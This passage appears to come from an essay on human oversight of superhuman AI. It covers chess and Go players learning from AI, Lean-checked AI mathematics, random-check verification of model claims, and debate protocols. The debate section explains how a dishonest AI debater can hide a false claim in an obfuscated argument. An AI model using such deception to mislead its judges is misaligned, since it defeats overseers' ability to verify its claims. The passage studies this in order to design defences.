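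The grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, each received four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They chose a move in every puzzle, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines of play for those puzzles, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero chose it. The scores below come from the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

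| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where a black pawn could chase it away, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the black king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later and still stand better. Without it, the sacrifice loses. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing it. On new puzzles about the same concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

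Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least about 0.3 for whole-number changes with this many rises and falls. Still, chance alone would not often produce a gain this large.

It is less clear whether the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may only have learned to look for odder moves, though they think players at this level already do. A control group that studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions could have helped test this, and the researchers tested their AI student that way.

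A dozen or so worked examples seem to have been enough for the grandmasters to learn from, which is encouraging, but the result covers only people who had already spent most of their lives on chess. Their study time was also fixed, and they might have understood more with longer.

The concepts had also passed a test of whether AlphaZero could teach them to a weaker copy of itself, so success with them doesn't show that people could learn all the others. The 97.6% figure doesn't show that most concepts are unteachable either, because the researchers attribute it to the requirement that the student not already know the concept.

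### Go after AlphaGo

Many more people have been learning from machines in Go. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used the program KataGo to assess 5.8 million moves that people played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, they compared the player's chance of winning after the move with the chance after the program's best move. The quality of human moves changed little from 1950 to 2016. It rose substantially after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and programs of similar strength became publicly available in 2017.

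*Computers and chess masters*, a review, reports that players' move quality rose by over half a percentage point within a year of a strong free program's release, and that the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Players in the Korean army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly while their peers with access did, which is good evidence that the program caused the improvement.

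Two years is far longer than any experimenter would give a judge, but it isn't long for a profession. The levelling off is more worrying. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, whereas AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. A player 1,285 points behind would expect to win about one game in 1,600. Some of that gap comes from computing power rather than from knowledge that people failed to learn.

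People may also have adopted the programs' moves without understanding them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a steep rise since 2017 in how often human players choose the same moves as such a program, and raises the possibility that they are copying. A player can memorise an opening without knowing why it works. An overseer who had learned this way would be little help when a model did something unfamiliar.

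Go programs also kept improving while people studied them. In 2017 a version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that AlphaGo Zero beat that version 89–11 a few months later. Anyone trying to fully understand the earlier version's play would have been studying an outdated program long before they finished.

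### New words for a machine's concepts

Grandmasters can learn a pattern from examples without having a name for it, but in other fields an overseer would probably need words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new ones. It starts from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, the same difficulty as ontology mismatch, and treats understanding AI as a communication problem. A good new word would be useful in many situations and still convey something precise.

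In their demonstration, one new word controls the length of a language model's answers and another makes the answers more varied. People already understand length and variety, so only the model had to learn something. The demonstration therefore gives little idea of how long a person would need to learn a concept from a model.

Naming a concept also doesn't explain it. Deutsch believes people can understand any explanation, but even if he is right, somebody has to produce one, and Schut and colleagues could only roughly describe the concepts they found.

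### What a proof checker guarantees

In October 2026, OpenAI published mathematics that few people had yet had time to understand. An unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. It also reports that a typical result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Human experts usually take months or years to review a major result.

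Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematics. An author writes the definitions, theorem and argument in Lean, and the program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The author can skip a step by writing "sorry", but the program records the omission. Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs of ten earlier results, which OpenAI published in August, contained no skipped steps. A reader who trusts Lean can accept that the theorem follows from the definitions without understanding the proof or trusting the model that wrote it.

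Lean can't check whether a theorem states what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous and very hard problem, but accidentally defines "prime" to include every odd number. The theorem is now easy to prove, because any even number n is the sum of 1 and n − 1, which are both odd. Lean would correctly accept the proof, since it proves the theorem as written. Authors can also make the subtler mistake of including assumptions that contradict each other, from which any statement can be proved.

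A hurried mathematician who missed the bad definition would see the problem once someone pointed to it, but a person who doesn't know what a prime is wouldn't. Lean therefore spares an overseer from having to understand the whole proof, but they still have to understand the statement and its definitions. That left much less to understand for the ten results in August, whose manuscript ran to 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). But Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* points out that experts still had to validate the translation from informal proof to code. One of the October results concerns the Hodge conjecture for a class of objects called CM abelian varieties, and most people would need years of study just to understand the statement.

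OpenAI says that some of the results without a formal proof could contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. It also reports that on the day after the release, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. If each family has one main result, roughly 216 had no formal version. At a month each, one specialist would need 18 years to check them. For mathematicians in the right fields, this is mostly a time gap. It would shrink if more of them helped check the proofs or if OpenAI added more formal proofs, as it plans to.

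The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the results. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports their view that people still need time to understand the work and fit it into existing knowledge. An overseer can confirm a theorem without understanding it, and for some purposes that is enough. But an overseer can rely on the proof checker Lean only if somebody can write the question as a theorem, and nobody knows how to do that for "the diamond is still in the vault" or "this plan won't hurt anyone".

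### How much a passed check is worth

An overseer can check parts of an answer even without a formal proof. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when a person can accept a model's claim based on such checks, without seeing how the model reached it. In their main example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no speaker having two talks at once, then picks requirements at random and checks each against the records. One failure is enough to reject the claim. If at least one of J requirements fails, each check has at least a 1/J chance of finding a failure, whatever the model says.

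Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that they do carry it out correctly. The chance that a false claim passes the check in practice is then at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person's evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, they accept the claim only once the evidence reaches 20. But every extra check gives a true claim another chance to fail, because the model may cite the wrong record or the person may misread the right one.

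The table applies these rules, assuming that the person does 99% of checks correctly and the model answers 99% of questions adequately. The last row is a randomised test of whether someone has multiplied two large grids of numbers correctly. Each run of the test has at least a one-in-two chance of detecting a wrong result.

| Claim | Highest chance that a false claim passes a correct check | Checks needed | Lowest chance of accepting a true claim |
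|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule with 10 requirements | 90% | 29 | 56% |
| Schedule with 100 requirements | 99% | 302 | 0.2% |
| Multiplication of two tables | 50% | 5 | 90% |

The method works well for the multiplication because a single mistake affects many of the possible checks. For the schedules, it is worse than reading the list, since going through ten requirements once takes ten checks and would catch a lone conflict 99% of the time.

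Zhang and colleagues state that each application needs its own values of q and c. The claim must also have a definite truth value, and the person must have enough stamina to reach the threshold. An organiser can compare two times on a timetable, but a layperson who picks a random line of the topology proof can't tell whether it is sound. The layperson's c may be close to zero, and then even thousands of passed checks would be very weak evidence that the proof is sound. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations on GPQA and another set of hard questions, with a second model as the reviewer. The answers that the reviewer accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No people took part, so the simulations don't estimate c for human reviewers.

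### When nobody can find the flaw

A debater could make random checks unnecessary by pointing the judge to the faulty step. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a case in which this fails. In an *obfuscated argument*, a dishonest debater splits a false claim into many steps that all look sound. At least one step is wrong, but nobody, including the debaters, can work out which.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) illustrates this with an example about prime numbers, which it credits to Barnes. A dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no publicly known method would find its factors in a practical time on ordinary computers. The debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and asserts, for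 each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these assertions is false.

The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but has to guess which to challenge. A wrong guess moves the debate to a range that has no factor in it, where the dishonest debater is telling the truth. A correct guess leads to another 1,000 smaller ranges, so the chance of guessing right twice is one in a million.

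Here the judge could run the quick test and ignore the debate. An argument about whether a plan is safe may have no such test. An honest debater could then say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater could also say about a sound argument. Giving the judge a week instead of five minutes wouldn't help, and neither would teaching the judge everything the debaters know, because the debaters can't find the flaw either.

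### Giving odds on every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the *prover*, breaks the claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, gives a probability that each one is true. The prover then chooses one and argues that the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that claim. The models earn rewards in every round.

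In the example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 assertions a probability of 99.9%. These probabilities allow for one false assertion, so the estimator doesn't have to accept that the number is prime. To do well, the prover must show that one of the probabilities is badly wrong, which it can't do if it can't tell which range contains the factor. It could pick a range at random and argue that the probability should be 100%. It would usually be right, but this would correct the estimator by only a tenth of a percentage point.

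The idea behind this is *computational indistinguishability*, which means that no feasible computation can tell two things apart. If the prover can't distinguish the false assertion from the true ones, it can't exploit an estimator that treats them all alike. The prover might try the same trick in the next round, on the disputed claim. In their outline of the proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this would make the estimator's probability wrong by at most 1/q², where q is now the number of smaller claims. Even if all q probabilities were wrong by that much in the same direction, the errors would add up to only 1/q, or a thousandth for 1,000 claims.

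With this protection, an honest prover can win only if there is a *stable* argument for the truth, meaning one whose conclusion barely changes when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. A case that rests on several independent pieces of evidence can be stable, because it survives some doubt about each of them. But if a proof has 1,000 steps that all have to hold, slight doubt about each step greatly changes the conclusion. An estimator that gives every step 99.9% and treats the steps as independent will give the whole proof only a 37% chance of holding, even if it is correct. The method avoids being fooled by unstable false arguments partly by giving up on unstable arguments in general, including true ones. Nobody knows how many of the questions that matter for safety have stable arguments.

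The estimator also needs about as much computing power as the prover, or the prover might recognise a pattern that the estimator misses. When the claims are too small to split, a human has to judge them correctly. That is a reasonable requirement for a judge who lacks only time, because each remaining question is short. But if one of those claims is the false one that the region shared by infinitely many open sets is always open, a layperson may well accept it, and there is no smaller question to ask them.
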